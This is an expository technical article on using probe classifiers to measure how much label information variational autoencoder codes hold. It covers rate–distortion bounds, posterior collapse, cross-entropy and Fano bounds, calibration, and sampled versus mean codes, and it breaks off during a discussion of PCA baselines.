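# Measuring the semantic content of latent codes with probe classifiers, and whether linear separability is the right criterion

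## Latent codes, labels and probe classifiers

A latent code is a vector of numbers that a neural network computes from an input such as an image or a sentence, and it is usually much shorter than the input. Training determines what the coordinates represent, and people can rarely tell what that is by looking at them. For example, a code of 64 real numbers for a picture of a handwritten 7 looks like any other list of 64 numbers. To find out whether the code contains information about the digit, researchers usually train a separate classifier, called a probe, to predict the digit from the code alone. They then measure how often the probe is correct on codes that weren't used to train it.

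*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists probes among the most widely used tools for analysing the internal representations of neural networks. Probes are easy to train, but their scores are harder to interpret, because a score depends on the probe and the label the researcher chose as well as on the code. Much of the literature is about how to separate these influences.

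### Autoencoders and variational autoencoders

An autoencoder consists of two networks, an encoder that turns an input x into a code z and a decoder that turns z into a reconstruction of x. Training uses no labels and adjusts both networks to bring the reconstruction as close to the input as possible. If the code were as large as the input, the networks could learn only to copy the input, so designers make the code smaller. *Advances in Variational Inference* (2017) describes the resulting shape as an hourglass, whose bottleneck forces the network towards a compact representation.

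An ordinary autoencoder maps each input to a single point in code space, and its training doesn't constrain the space between those points. Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) showed the effect of this on text in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*. They decoded points along a path between the codes of two English sentences and got ungrammatical strings such as "horses the favorite any animal".

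Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, replaced the point with a probability distribution. Their model is the variational autoencoder, or VAE. Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, write its three components as follows:

- The encoder e(z|x) is a distribution over codes for the input x. Most often it is a Gaussian, and a network computes its mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x). To draw a code, one draws standard Gaussian noise ε and sets z = μ(x) + σ(x)ε, coordinate by coordinate.
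- The marginal m(z) is one distribution over codes that does not depend on the input, commonly a standard Gaussian. Many papers call it the prior.
- The decoder d(x|z) is a distribution over inputs for each code z.

A VAE's encoder adds noise, so encoding the same image twice gives two different vectors. Bowman and colleagues describe the codes as soft ellipsoidal regions that fill the latent space. Removing both the noise and the training term that pulls the encoder's distribution towards the prior turns the VAE into an ordinary autoencoder.

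### Entropy, mutual information and the data processing inequality

Questions about what a code holds need a unit of account, and information theory supplies one. The entropy of a label Y measures how uncertain somebody is about it before seeing anything:

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)$$

Entropy is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms. For ten equally frequent classes, it is ln 10 = 2.30 nats, or 3.32 bits. This figure recurs throughout work on MNIST, the standard dataset of handwritten digit images, whose ten classes are nearly equally frequent.

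The conditional entropy H(Y|Z) is the uncertainty about the label that remains, on average, once the code is known. The mutual information is the difference:

$$I(Y;Z) = H(Y) - H(Y|Z)$$

This quantity is the label information in the code. It ranges from zero, when the code and label are independent, to H(Y), when the code determines the label. It is related to accuracy but measured on a different scale. For example, if a code always narrows the digit down to two equally likely candidates, H(Y|Z) is ln 2 = 0.69 nats and the label information is 1.61 nats. That is about 70% of the total, yet the best possible classifier would still be wrong half the time.

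The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a distribution p to a distribution q is the average of log(p/q) under p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q are identical.

An encoder sees the image and never the label. In such a chain, Y → X → Z, the data processing inequality holds:

$$I(Y;Z) \le I(Y;X)$$

By the data processing inequality, a code computed from an image cannot contain more information about the label than the image does. Likewise, a reconstruction decoded from the code alone cannot contain more information about the label than the code does. The inequality also implies that I(Y;Z), the information the code contains about the label, cannot exceed I(X;Z), the information it contains about the image.

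### Rate, distortion and the ELBO

For real images nobody can compute I(X;Z) exactly, because that would require the true distribution of the data. Alemi and colleagues bracket it between two quantities that a VAE does make available. The rate is the average KL divergence from the encoder's distribution to the marginal, and the distortion is the decoder's average negative log-likelihood of the input given its code:

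$$R = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{e(z|x)}{m(z)}\right], \qquad D = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log d(x|z)\right]$$

The rate equals I(X;Z) plus a penalty, namely the KL divergence from the actual mixture of all codes to m(z). Since the penalty cannot be negative, the rate is an upper bound on I(X;Z). The distortion equals H(X|Z) plus a similar penalty for an imperfect decoder, so it is at least H(X) − I(X;Z). Together:

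$$H(X) - D \;\le\; I(X;Z) \;\le\; R$$

For discrete data, such as images with a finite set of pixel values, distortion is zero or positive, and lower is better. Papers are not always consistent about the sign. *Dueling Decoders* (Seybold, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) omits the minus sign from the equation that defines distortion but lists distortion as positive in the results.

Standard VAE training maximises the evidence lower bound (ELBO), a lower bound on the log-probability that the model assigns to the data. The ELBO equals −(D + R). One can read D + R as the length of a two-part message, with R nats to transmit the code and D nats to transmit the information about the image that the code doesn't contain. A common variant, the β-VAE, minimises D + βR instead, which penalises rate less than the standard VAE does if β is below 1 and more if β is above 1.

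The sum of the rate and distortion doesn't show how much each contributes. Alemi and colleagues trained one architecture on black-and-white MNIST images at several values of β. At β = 1.1, the rate was 0.0004 nats and the distortion was 80.6. At β = 1.0, the rate was 6.2 and the distortion was 74.1. The totals are nearly equal, at 80.6 and 80.3, but the first model reconstructed an 8 as a 3, while the second reconstructed a 2 as a 2 with an added loop at the bottom.

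The information that codes carry about the label cannot exceed I(X;Z), so it cannot exceed the rate either. The first model's codes hold at most 0.0004 of the 2.30 nats needed to identify the digit. The second model's rate is more than twice 2.30 nats, so its codes could identify the digit, but the rate does not show whether they do.

### Posterior collapse

The β = 1.1 run is an example of posterior collapse. *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (2019) defines this as the state in which, for every input, both the encoder's distribution over codes and the one implied by the decoder equal the marginal. The codes are then pure noise. The decoder may still generate excellent images, but they don't depend on the input.

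Whether this happens depends heavily on the decoder. A simple image decoder treats pixels as independent of one another once the code is fixed, so the code is the only place where the pixels' common structure can reside. An autoregressive decoder generates pixels or words one at a time, and each prediction draws on everything generated so far as well as on the code:

$$d(x|z) = \prod_i d(x_i \mid z, x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

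Delete z from the right-hand side and the formula can still represent any distribution over x whatever.

In early work by Bowman and colleagues, most straightforward training runs on text drove the KL term to zero and left a plain language model. To prevent this, they phased in the KL term gradually during training and hid some of the preceding words from the decoder. With these changes, the model had a KL term of only 2 within a total loss of 101 on the Penn Treebank, a standard corpus of English text. A language model with no code did slightly better, with a loss of 100. The code became useful when the researchers hid all the preceding words. The KL term rose to 15, and the VAE had a loss of 125, compared with 135 for a language model that also could not see those words.

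They put much of the blame on optimisation. Early in training the codes are mostly noise, the decoder learns to do without them, and after that hardly any training signal reaches the encoder. Chen, Kingma and colleagues (2016), in *Variational Lossy Autoencoder*, argued that collapse would usually occur even with perfect optimisation. Their argument starts from another way of splitting the same total:

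$$D + R = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p(x)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(e(z|x)\,\|\,p(z|x)\right)\right]$$

Here p(x) is the probability that the marginal and decoder together assign to the input, and p(z|x) is the distribution over codes that they imply for it. The first term cannot fall below H(X), the entropy of the data. The second penalizes any mismatch between the encoder and p(z|x), and in practice a Gaussian encoder nearly always has some mismatch. If the decoder is strong enough to reach H(X) without the code, then p(z|x) is just m(z), and the encoder can match it exactly by outputting m(z) for every input, which makes the second term zero. A model that does use its code can at best equal this result. It follows, as Chen and colleagues put it, that the code holds only the information that the decoder cannot model locally.

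A toy experiment by Alemi and colleagues is consistent with this. They generated data from a hidden binary variable that shared 0.5 nats of information with the observations. A flexible VAE trained with the ordinary ELBO reproduced the data distribution almost perfectly at a rate of 0.0002 nats, but its codes mixed the two hidden classes completely. When the same model was trained to minimise distortion at a rate of 0.5 nats, its codes formed two clusters that matched the classes. Dozens of random restarts gave essentially the same results. The researchers could choose that target rate because they had generated the data and knew how much information the hidden variable shared with the observations, which is not known for real datasets.

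Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, derive a threshold for collapse, which sets in when the decoder's noise variance exceeds the largest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix. This eigenvalue is the variance along the direction in which the data vary most. They too conclude that collapse is more than an optimisation failure. *λ-VAE* (2026) gives another explanation for collapse and a remedy based on it.

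### Probes

To probe a code, researchers freeze the trained network, encode a set of labelled inputs, train a classifier c(y|z) on the resulting pairs of code and label, and test it on held-out codes. Training the classifier does not update the encoder, so probing leaves the codes unchanged. The usual measures are accuracy and cross-entropy, which is the average of −log c(y|z) over the held-out codes and bounds H(Y|Z) from above.

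The term "probe" comes from Alain and Bengio (2016), who compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They fitted linear classifiers to the features at successive layers of image classifiers, including ResNet-50 and Inception v3, to predict the same classes as the networks themselves. The probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, and in ResNet-50 it went from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last layer they probed.

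A linear probe computes one score per class as a weighted sum of the code's coordinates plus a constant, and a softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

$$c(y|z) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wz + b)$$

A linear probe divides code space into regions with flat boundaries. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) probe puts one or more nonlinear hidden layers before the scores, so its boundaries can bend. Seybold and colleagues used both on the same codes, with a single-layer linear probe and an MLP probe that had two hidden layers of 200 units each. For a 64-dimensional code and ten classes, the linear probe has 650 adjustable parameters and the MLP probe has 55,210.

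The choice of probe can decide the result. For example, a code might have two coordinates spread evenly around zero, with the label "same" if their signs agree and "different" if they do not. The code determines the label completely, so it carries the full ln 2 nats of label information. A linear probe does barely better than guessing, because no straight line separates the two classes, but a small MLP probe can learn the rule easily. A low score may therefore mean either that the information is absent or that the probe is not expressive enough to extract it, as Barez and colleagues point out.

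### The label is a choice

Alain and Bengio describe a probe as a way to ask whether some part of a model has information about a factor, but they leave the factor unspecified, so a person has to choose it. The digit in an image is a convenient stand-in for semantic content because people recognise it at once and datasets record it, but a VAE's objective doesn't distinguish it from other factors. Fertig, Arbabi and Alemi (2018), in *β-VAEs can retain label information even at high compression*, observe that from the standpoint of information theory "any information is salient", so a nat of information about slant or stroke width counts as much as a nat about the digit.

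They illustrate the point with a bag of 100 balls, three of them red. Someone who blindly draws 70 balls will get all three red ones about a third of the time, but someone who draws ten will do so only about once in a thousand tries, so success with ten would suggest that the draw wasn't blind. The red balls stand for the 3.3 bits of the digit label, and the bag for the roughly 115 bits of a black-and-white MNIST image. A heavily compressed code may contain those 3.3 bits or may use its whole capacity for other information.

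Designers can choose what information the code holds by restricting the decoder's input. Chen and colleagues show that a decoder given only a small window of neighbouring pixels can model texture without the code, which leaves the code to hold global shape. If the decoder instead receives only a heavily down-sampled version of the picture, the code has to hold the fine detail. Such a code can have a high rate and still do badly on a probe for object identity.

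A dataset has no single natural label. Images in Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters that Fertig and colleagues also used, can be labelled by alphabet, of which there are 50, or by character, of which there are 1,623. If the classes were equally frequent, the alphabet label would have an entropy of 3.9 nats and the character label 7.4. A probe can predict one label well and the other poorly from the same codes.

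Once the label is fixed, three questions remain. The first is how much information about the label the code holds, and how closely a trained classifier can measure it. The second is whether a linear probe is the right instrument, since it can detect only what flat boundaries separate. The third is what we learn beyond the probe's measurement if the decoder returns a faithful image, or one that people would still call a 7.

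## Estimating label information from sampled codes

Researchers estimate the label information I(Y;Z) after the encoder's training has finished, from pairs of codes and labels. When the encoder adds noise, the procedure is as follows:

1. Freeze the encoder and divide the labelled inputs into a training set, a validation set and a test set.
2. For each training input x, draw N codes from e(z|x) and give every one of them the label of x.
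3. Train a classifier c(y|z) on these pairs by minimising its cross-entropy. Use the validation inputs to decide when to stop and which settings to keep.
4. Draw codes for the test inputs in the same way.
5. Compute the probe's accuracy and cross-entropy on the test codes.

The split in the first step has to be by input, not by code. If we draw ten codes for each image, pool them and hold out a random tenth, nearly every held-out code will have siblings from the same image in the training set. Siblings scatter around the same mean μ(x), so a flexible probe can memorise the label for each small region of code space and do well on the held-out codes without learning a rule that works on new images. It could do this even if each image's label were assigned at random. Telling 10,000 images apart takes only ln 10,000 ≈ 9.2 nats, which many codes can hold. The resulting score would apply only to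 those 10,000 images, where any code that identifies the image also determines its label.

Sampling more codes per input doesn't make up for having too few inputs. A thousand test images with 100 codes each yield 100,000 predictions, but the predictions for one image tend to be right or wrong together. At 91% accuracy, the standard error could be as large as 0.9 percentage points, while a formula that treats all 100,000 predictions as independent would give 0.09.

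It also matters whether the encoder was trained on the images used for the probe, since it may fit those more closely than new ones. *A Note on Generalization in Variational Autoencoders* (2023) avoids this problem by taking all the probe's data from the test set of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. It splits that set into separate parts for training and testing the probe. Seybold and colleagues define their score on held-out inputs, but their implementation notes describe probes trained and scored on codes from the test set, with no mention of a split. If they used the same images for both, their figures are somewhat optimistic.

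### From cross-entropy to a bound

The best possible probe would output p(y|z), the true probability of each label given the code. Bayes' rule gives a formula for it:

$$p(y|z) = \frac{\sum_x p(x)\,p(y|x)\,e(z|x)}{\sum_x p(x)\,e(z|x)}$$

Nobody can evaluate the formula for real data, because the sums run over every image that could occur. The trained classifier c(y|z) is a substitute, and its expected cross-entropy L splits into two parts once one adds and subtracts log p(y|z):

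$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log c(y|z)\right] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[-\log p(y|z)\right]}_{H(Y|Z)} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(y|z)}{c(y|z)}\right]}_{\mathbb{E}_z\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(p(y|z)\,\|\,c(y|z)\right)\right]}$$

No probe can reduce the first part. The second is the price of using c in place of p, and as an average of KL divergences it cannot be negative. Hence L is at least H(Y|Z), and

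$$I(Y;Z) = H(Y) - H(Y|Z) \;\ge\; H(Y) - L$$

Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016) derived this bound in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* as part of an objective for training the encoder and classifier together, with labels. With a frozen encoder the algebra is the same, but only the classifier can change, so a rise in H(Y) − L means that the probe has improved, not the code. *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training* (2020) applies the bound to the hidden activations of a network. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, apply it to vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches.

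Because the bound is one-sided, a low cross-entropy shows that the label information is there, but a high one may only mean that a poor probe has made the KL term large. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) concludes that the best estimate comes from whichever probe predicts the label best, since that probe gives the tightest bound. Huang and colleagues add that the probe must be trained to convergence with suitable regularisation, and that the probe family must be able to approximate p(y|z) closely. They therefore try several families.

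Papers sometimes conflate the bound with the quantity it bounds. Seybold and colleagues call the probe's score the label distortion and write it as H(Y|Z) = H(Y) − I(Y;Z). The equation is correct for H(Y|Z), but a trained classifier's cross-entropy equals H(Y|Z) only if the classifier is perfect. Fertig and colleagues also call the score the label distortion, but they write that it is at least H(Y) − I(Y;Z).

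Two of the VAEs that Seybold and colleagues trained on black-and-white MNIST, for example, differ in how their decoders were trained. The MLP probe had a label distortion (cross-entropy) of 0.31 nats on the first VAE's codes and 1.34 nats on the second's. With H(Y) = 2.30 nats, the first VAE's codes carry at least 2.30 − 0.31 = 1.99 nats about the digit, or 86% of the information needed to identify it. The second VAE's codes carry at least 0.96 nats, or 42%. A cross-entropy of 0.31 nats means that the probe gave the true digit a probability of e^(−0.31) = 0.73, as a geometric mean over the test codes. At 1.34 nats, this probability is 0.26, compared with 0.10 for random guessing.

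These figures bound H(Y|Z) only up to sampling error. The inequality holds for the expected cross-entropy, but a test set gives an average over a finite number of inputs, which can fall below H(Y|Z) by chance. If the loss has a standard deviation of 1 nat across images, the standard error is 0.01 nats with 10,000 test images and 0.1 nats with 100. Trying many probes and reporting the one with the best test score adds a downward bias, so the probe should be chosen on the validation set. The spreads that Seybold and colleagues report, 0.06 and 0.08 nats, are standard deviations over three training runs of the VAE, not standard errors over test images.

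Estimating mutual information from samples is hard in general. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) proves that methods guaranteeing a lower bound for every distribution have severe statistical limits, because entropy is difficult to bound from below. Cross-entropy bounds entropy from above without these limits, but the difference between two estimated cross-entropies may be above or below the true mutual information, because either estimate may be too high. Label probes mostly avoid this problem, because H(Y) comes from class frequencies that researchers know or can count, and only H(Y|Z) needs a trained model.

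A label with many parts needs one more step. Huang and colleagues wanted to know whether a network's representation of a scene contains the information about which objects are present, for instance a red square and a blue circle as opposed to a blue square and a red circle. Their label is a list of K yes-or-no entries, one for each possible object, so it has 2^K possible values, far too many to treat as separate classes. They therefore train a probe for each entry that receives the representation and the true values of the preceding entries:

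$$c(y|z) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} c(y_k \mid y_1, \dots, y_{k-1}, z)$$

The cross-entropies of the K probes add up to an upper bound on H(Y|Z). If the probes were not given the preceding entries, the sum would still be an upper bound, but a looser one, because it would count uncertainty shared by several entries more than once. Dividing the resulting information estimate by H(Y) allows comparison between datasets whose labels differ in entropy. By this measure, the single vector a vision transformer uses to summarise an image contained less than half of the information about which objects were present. The estimate is a lower bound, so this conclusion depends on how close the best probe was to optimal.

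### What accuracy implies

Many papers report only a probe's accuracy. Fano's inequality, a standard result of information theory, turns an error rate into a bound on H(Y|Z). Let P be the probability that the probe's best guess is wrong and K the number of classes. Then

$$H(Y|Z) \;\le\; h(P) + P\ln(K-1), \qquad h(P) = -P\ln P - (1-P)\ln(1-P)$$

To see why, suppose we know the code, and therefore the probe's guess, and learn the label in two stages. We first learn whether the guess is right, which resolves an uncertainty of at most h(P). We need the second stage only when the guess is wrong, which happens a fraction P of the time. K − 1 classes then remain, and the uncertainty among them is at most ln(K − 1).

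The MLP probe with a label distortion of 0.31 nats had an accuracy of 91%. With P = 0.09 and K = 10, h(P) is 0.303 nats and P ln 9 is 0.198, so H(Y|Z) is at most about 0.50 nats and the label information is at least 1.80. The cross-entropy gave a tighter bound, 1.99. On the other VAE, where accuracy was 48%, the difference is larger:

| Accuracy of the probe | Label distortion (nats) | Label information, from label distortion | Label information, from accuracy alone |
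|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | 0.31 | at least 1.99 | at least 1.80 |
| 48% | 1.34 | at least 0.96 | at least 0.47 |

Accuracy gives the weaker bound here because it depends only on the top guess. Two sets of codes can have the same best possible accuracy, 91%, but very different values of H(Y|Z). In the first set, every code leaves a 9% chance of error, spread evenly over the nine other digits. This is the worst case in Fano's inequality, and H(Y|Z) is 0.50 nats. In the second set, 82% of codes determine the digit and 18% leave two digits equally likely. The best guess is still right 91% of the time, but H(Y|Z) is only 0.18 × ln 2 = 0.12 nats.

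### Sampled codes and mean codes

The procedure above samples codes from the encoder's distribution, but much of the literature gives the probe the mean μ(x) instead. Bonheme and Grzes (2021), in *Be More Active!*, note that downstream tasks generally use the means, and *Trading Information between Latents in Hierarchical Variational Autoencoders* (2023) trains its classifiers on the modes of the encoder's distributions, which are the means when the distributions are Gaussian. Using the mean is convenient, but it does not measure I(Y;Z).

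Consider two equally frequent classes and a code with a single coordinate. The encoder gives every input of one class a mean of +1 and every input of the other a mean of −1, and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. A probe that receives the means makes no errors, so the means carry the full 1 bit of label information. Sampled codes overlap. The best rule is to guess the class from the sign of z, and it is right whenever the noise doesn't carry the code across zero, which has a probability of 0.841. The log-odds of the positive class, given the code, come to exactly 2z, so the label information is

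$$I(Y;Z) = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{N}(1,1)}\left[\log_2\left(1+e^{-2z}\right)\right] = 1 - 0.514 = 0.486 \text{ bits}$$

by numerical integration. The sampled code therefore holds slightly less than half of the label information that the mean holds.

The rate shows that the discrepancy is one of principle. The rate is an upper bound on the information Z conveys about the input. With a standard Gaussian as the marginal, the KL divergence from either encoder distribution to the marginal is half a nat, so the rate is 0.72 bits. The 0.486 bits in the sampled codes is within this bound, but the 1 bit found in the means exceeds it. This is possible because the bound applies to codes with noise added, and the means have none. If the means move to +0.01 and −0.01, a probe can still separate them perfectly, but the sampled codes allow an accuracy of only 50.4%. A VAE very close to posterior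 collapse can thus score well on mean codes.

How much this matters depends on the encoder. Bonheme and Grzes study VAEs in which the coordinates of the code are of two kinds. Active coordinates have little noise, so a sample nearly equals the mean. Passive coordinates have a nearly constant mean and noise with a standard deviation near 1, so a sample is almost pure noise, which the decoder does not use. Some coordinates are active for certain inputs and passive for others. Bonheme and Grzes prove that, in this regime, mean and sampled codes can differ only in coordinates that are passive at least some of the time. In the mean codes, the passive coordinates were nearly constant but strongly correlated with other coordinates, and Bonheme and Grzes suggest that removing them before a downstream task may help. A probe could use these small variations, particularly if it is trained on coordinates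 rescaled to the same variance, as is common for classifiers.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Improving VAE-based Representation Learning*, measured the effect on accuracy. They trained four VAEs on greyscale MNIST with 32-dimensional codes and the same encoder architecture. The decoders differed in how many already generated pixels they could draw on, and the more they could draw on, the noisier the learned encoder was. The researchers then fitted a small neural network to the codes in each of several forms:

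| Pixels the decoder can draw on | One sampled code | Average over 100 samples | Mean code | Mean and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3% | 97.8% | 97.9% | 98.0% |
| Up to 1 pixel away | 94.5% | 97.4% | 97.8% | 97.9% |
| Up to 2 pixels away | 90.5% | 96.0% | 96.9% | 97.1% |
| All preceding pixels | 89.3% | 95.6% | 96.8% | 97.1% |

The four models are within about one percentage point of one another on mean codes but eight points apart on single samples. From the mean codes alone, a reader would conclude that the choice of decoder hardly affected the label information.

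A probe on the means is appropriate when an application will use the means, because it measures what the application will receive. Comparisons with the rate or the data processing inequality call for samples, because the Z in both is the sampled code, which is also what the decoder receives during training. In *Comparing the information content of probabilistic representation spaces*, Murphy, Dillavou and Bassett (2024) make a related argument against reducing the encoder's distributions to points. Two inputs whose distributions overlap are only partly distinguishable, and their means alone don't show this. Murphy et al. trained classifiers to identify which of 64 data points had produced a sampled code, and the classifiers' average predictions spread over several points in a pattern that matched the overlaps.

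### Averaging predictions over samples

The second column of accuracies in that table comes from a compromise, in which one draws S codes for a test input, runs the probe on each, and averages the predicted probabilities:

$$\bar{c}(y|x) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} c(y|z_s), \qquad z_s \sim e(z|x)$$

This differs from the procedure at the start of the section, which also draws several codes per input but scores each one separately and averages the scores. That procedure gives a less noisy estimate of the same quantity, L, whereas averaging the predictions before scoring changes the quantity being estimated. Because −log is convex, the loss of an average prediction is never higher than the average loss. The result is a bound on the label's uncertainty given all S codes together, but it no longer bounds H(Y|Z) for a single code and can fall below H(Y|Z). As S grows, the samples determine the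 encoder's mean and standard deviation more precisely, so the score moves towards what one could learn from those parameters. In the results of Zhang and colleagues, averages over 100 samples came within 1.2 percentage points of the mean codes for every model.

Alemi and colleagues compared single samples with averages over 12 samples in their label-trained networks on MNIST, while varying how strongly the objective penalised information about the image. Under a weak penalty, the encoder became nearly deterministic, so its samples hardly differed. At intermediate strengths, averaging reduced the error rate, and 12 samples seemed enough for the full benefit. Error rates were lowest at about the penalty strength where the benefit of averaging disappeared.

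### When accuracy and cross-entropy disagree

A probe can have excellent accuracy and a useless cross-entropy, because accuracy depends only on which class gets the highest probability, while cross-entropy depends on the probability itself. In the example with means at +1 and −1, the best probe has log-odds of 2z. Suppose someone trains a linear probe on the means and then scores it on sampled codes. The means are perfectly separable, so increasing the probe's weight always lowers the training loss, and the weight grows until training stops. If it reaches 10, the boundary is still at zero and accuracy on sampled codes is still 84%, the best possible. But the probe now assigns probabilities near 1 to almost all its predictions, including wrong ones, and its cross-entropy is 1.26 bits. A probe that always gave each class a probability of 0.5 would have a cross-entropy of 1 bit. The bound H(Y)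 − L is therefore −0.26 bits, which is valid but uninformative.

The probe's defect here is poor calibration. A classifier is calibrated if, among all the cases to which it assigns a probability of 80%, the class in question is correct 80% of the time. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, build on a known decomposition of the cross-entropy into a calibration error and what they call a refinement error. Write C for the whole vector of probabilities that the probe outputs. Then

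$$L = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(p(y|C)\,\|\,C\right)\right]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{H(Y|C)}_{\text{refinement error}}$$

The refinement error, H(Y|C), is the uncertainty about the label Y that remains once the probe's outputs C, and how to correct them, are known. The outputs are computed from the code Z, so by the data processing inequality H(Y|C) cannot be lower than H(Y|Z). Removing the calibration error therefore tightens the bound on label information and keeps it valid.

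A common way to remove most of it is temperature scaling, which multiplies the logarithms of the predicted probabilities by a single number and then renormalises the probabilities. This preserves the order of the classes, so accuracy doesn't change. In the example, a factor of 0.2 turns log-odds of 10z back into 2z, and the cross-entropy falls from 1.26 bits to 0.51. Like the probe, the factor has to be fitted on inputs outside the test set.

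The decomposition also affects when to stop training. Berta and colleagues tracked both errors while training an 18-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 and found that they reached their minima at different times. The version with the lowest validation loss, which is the one usually kept, therefore minimized neither error. They recommend applying temperature scaling to each version and keeping the scaled version with the lowest loss. Their experiments concern ordinary classifiers, but a probe is also a classifier, with codes as its inputs, and a large MLP probe trained on a few thousand codes can easily become overconfident. A comparison of two encoders by uncorrected cross-entropy could then partly reflect how overconfident each probe was.

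Averaged predictions can have the opposite fault. With means at +1 and −1 and many samples per input, the accuracy of the averaged prediction approaches 100%. But the average probability of the correct class approaches only 0.775, because the individual samples are ambiguous. The cross-entropy therefore approaches 0.37 bits, even though the samples together identify the label. Multiplying the probabilities would be more accurate than averaging them, because independent pieces of evidence combine by multiplication.

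### The bound in a grouped autoencoder

Bouchacourt, Tomioka and Nowozin (2017), in *Multi-Level Variational Autoencoder*, used the cross-entropy bound to test whether label information was in the intended part of the code. They train their VAE on groups of images that share a property, such as ten pictures of the same person, without labelling the property. The code has a content part, shared by all images in a group, and a style part, specific to each image. If the division works, a probe should predict the class from the content part but not from the style part.

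They trained one small neural network on sampled content codes and another on sampled style codes, with separate training, validation and test sets drawn from images the VAE had not seen. The networks predicted the digit on MNIST and the person's identity on MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of celebrity photographs. None of the people in the probe's data had appeared in the VAE's training data. By both accuracy and cross-entropy, the content code was about as informative about the class as the code of an ordinary VAE, while the style code was uninformative. In their supplement, they derive the inequality L ≥ H(Y|Z) but then report L as "conditional entropy in bits", although it is only an upper bound on that entropy. Seybold and colleagues later made the same mistake.

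Their scores also depend on how many images stand behind each code. To form the content code of a group, the model multiplies the Gaussian distributions that the encoder gives for the separate images:

$$\Sigma_G^{-1} = \sum_{i\in G}\Sigma_i^{-1}, \qquad \mu_G = \Sigma_G\sum_{i\in G}\Sigma_i^{-1}\mu_i$$

When codes from several images are pooled, their precisions (inverse variances) add, so the pooled code becomes less noisy with every image. In the example with means at +1 and −1, pooling four images of the same class would halve the standard deviation of the noise and raise the best possible accuracy from 84% to 98%. The cross-entropy for codes pooled from k images bounds the uncertainty that remains after k images, so it is comparable only with scores for the same k.

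Bouchacourt and colleagues trained each probe on codes pooled from a fixed number of images and tested it on codes pooled from that number or fewer. Codes pooled from fewer images are noisier than the training codes, as when a probe is trained on means and tested on samples, so the cross-entropy for single images may include considerable calibration error. The bound still holds, but it probably understates how much label information a single image's content code contains. The result for the style code needs more caution, because a high cross-entropy doesn't establish that label information is absent. A rate well below the 3.32 bits of the digit label would be stronger evidence that the style code cannot identify the digit.

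## Label information compared with rate, distortion and the ELBO

Researchers can compute a VAE's rate, distortion and ELBO without any labels. If one of these numbers also indicated how much label information the codes contain, nobody would need a probe. The rate does set an upper limit, since I(Y;Z) ≤ I(X;Z) ≤ R, and *Trading Information between Latents in Hierarchical Variational Autoencoders* turns it into a limit on accuracy. With M equally frequent classes, any classifier that receives sampled codes and has an accuracy α above 1/M must satisfy

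$$\ln M + \alpha\ln\alpha + (1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{M-1} \;\le\; R$$

Fano's inequality can be rearranged to give an upper limit on accuracy at a given rate. With ten classes, the limit is 69% at a rate of 1 nat. It reaches 100% at 2.30 nats, and at higher rates the inequality doesn't constrain accuracy.

A 10-nat code for an MNIST image could therefore hold the digit's identity and 7.7 nats of other information, or it could hold 10 nats about slant, stroke width and position and nothing that identifies the digit.

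The ELBO is also a poor guide to label information. Suppose the image determines the digit and we append the digit to an existing code. The lowest achievable distortion, H(X|Z), falls by H(Y|Z), which is at most 2.30 nats. The information the code holds about the image rises by the same amount, so the lowest achievable sum of distortion and rate is still H(X). For black-and-white MNIST, H(X) is about 80 nats, of which the digit makes up less than 3%. Differences in the sum mostly reflect how well the decoder models pixels.

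In natural images the label's share is smaller still. Premkumar (2025), in *On the Separability of Information in Diffusion Models*, studied networks that generate images by removing noise step by step, and compared the total information they store with the part that links images to their class labels. A large fraction of the total described fine detail such as texture. The tight correlations between neighbouring pixels that make up texture take a great deal of information to specify, but images of different classes share much of that texture.

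### Label information at high compression

Fertig and colleagues (2018) tested whether VAEs nevertheless preferentially encode label information when capacity is limited. They trained β-VAEs with several encoders, decoders and marginals, over a wide range of β, on binary MNIST and Omniglot. They then trained a probe with two fully connected layers on each model's codes and plotted the probe's label distortion against the model's rate and distortion.

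A low label distortion means little without something to compare it with, so they added baselines. The simplest is to compress each image losslessly into as few bits as possible and then discard bits at random. They put the entropy of binary MNIST at 79.78 nats and assumed that a file cut down to R nats would keep the same share of the label's entropy as of its total content. The label distortion is then

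$$C = H(Y)\left(1 - \frac{R}{79.78}\right)$$

At a rate of 8 nats, random discarding would keep 8/79.78, or about a tenth, of the label's entropy. That is 0.23 of the 2.30 nats, which leaves a label distortion of 2.07 nats. At a rate of 17 nats, it would keep 0.49 nats and leave a distortion of 1.81.

If anything, this line overstates how much label information random discarding would keep. When the bits of the compressed file are independent, the average share of label information kept can't exceed the share of bits kept, and it is smaller if the label depends on several bits jointly. For example, if the file has two bits and the label is whether they agree, keeping one bit preserves half the file but no label information. A model that does clearly better than the line has kept label information preferentially.

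Principal component analysis (PCA), which projects the images onto the k directions in which they vary most, provides a tougher comparison. Fertig and colleagues rescaled the projections to unit variance, added Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and calculated the rate as if the data were Gaussian:

$$R_{\mathrm{PCA}} = \frac{k}{2}\ln\left(1+\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

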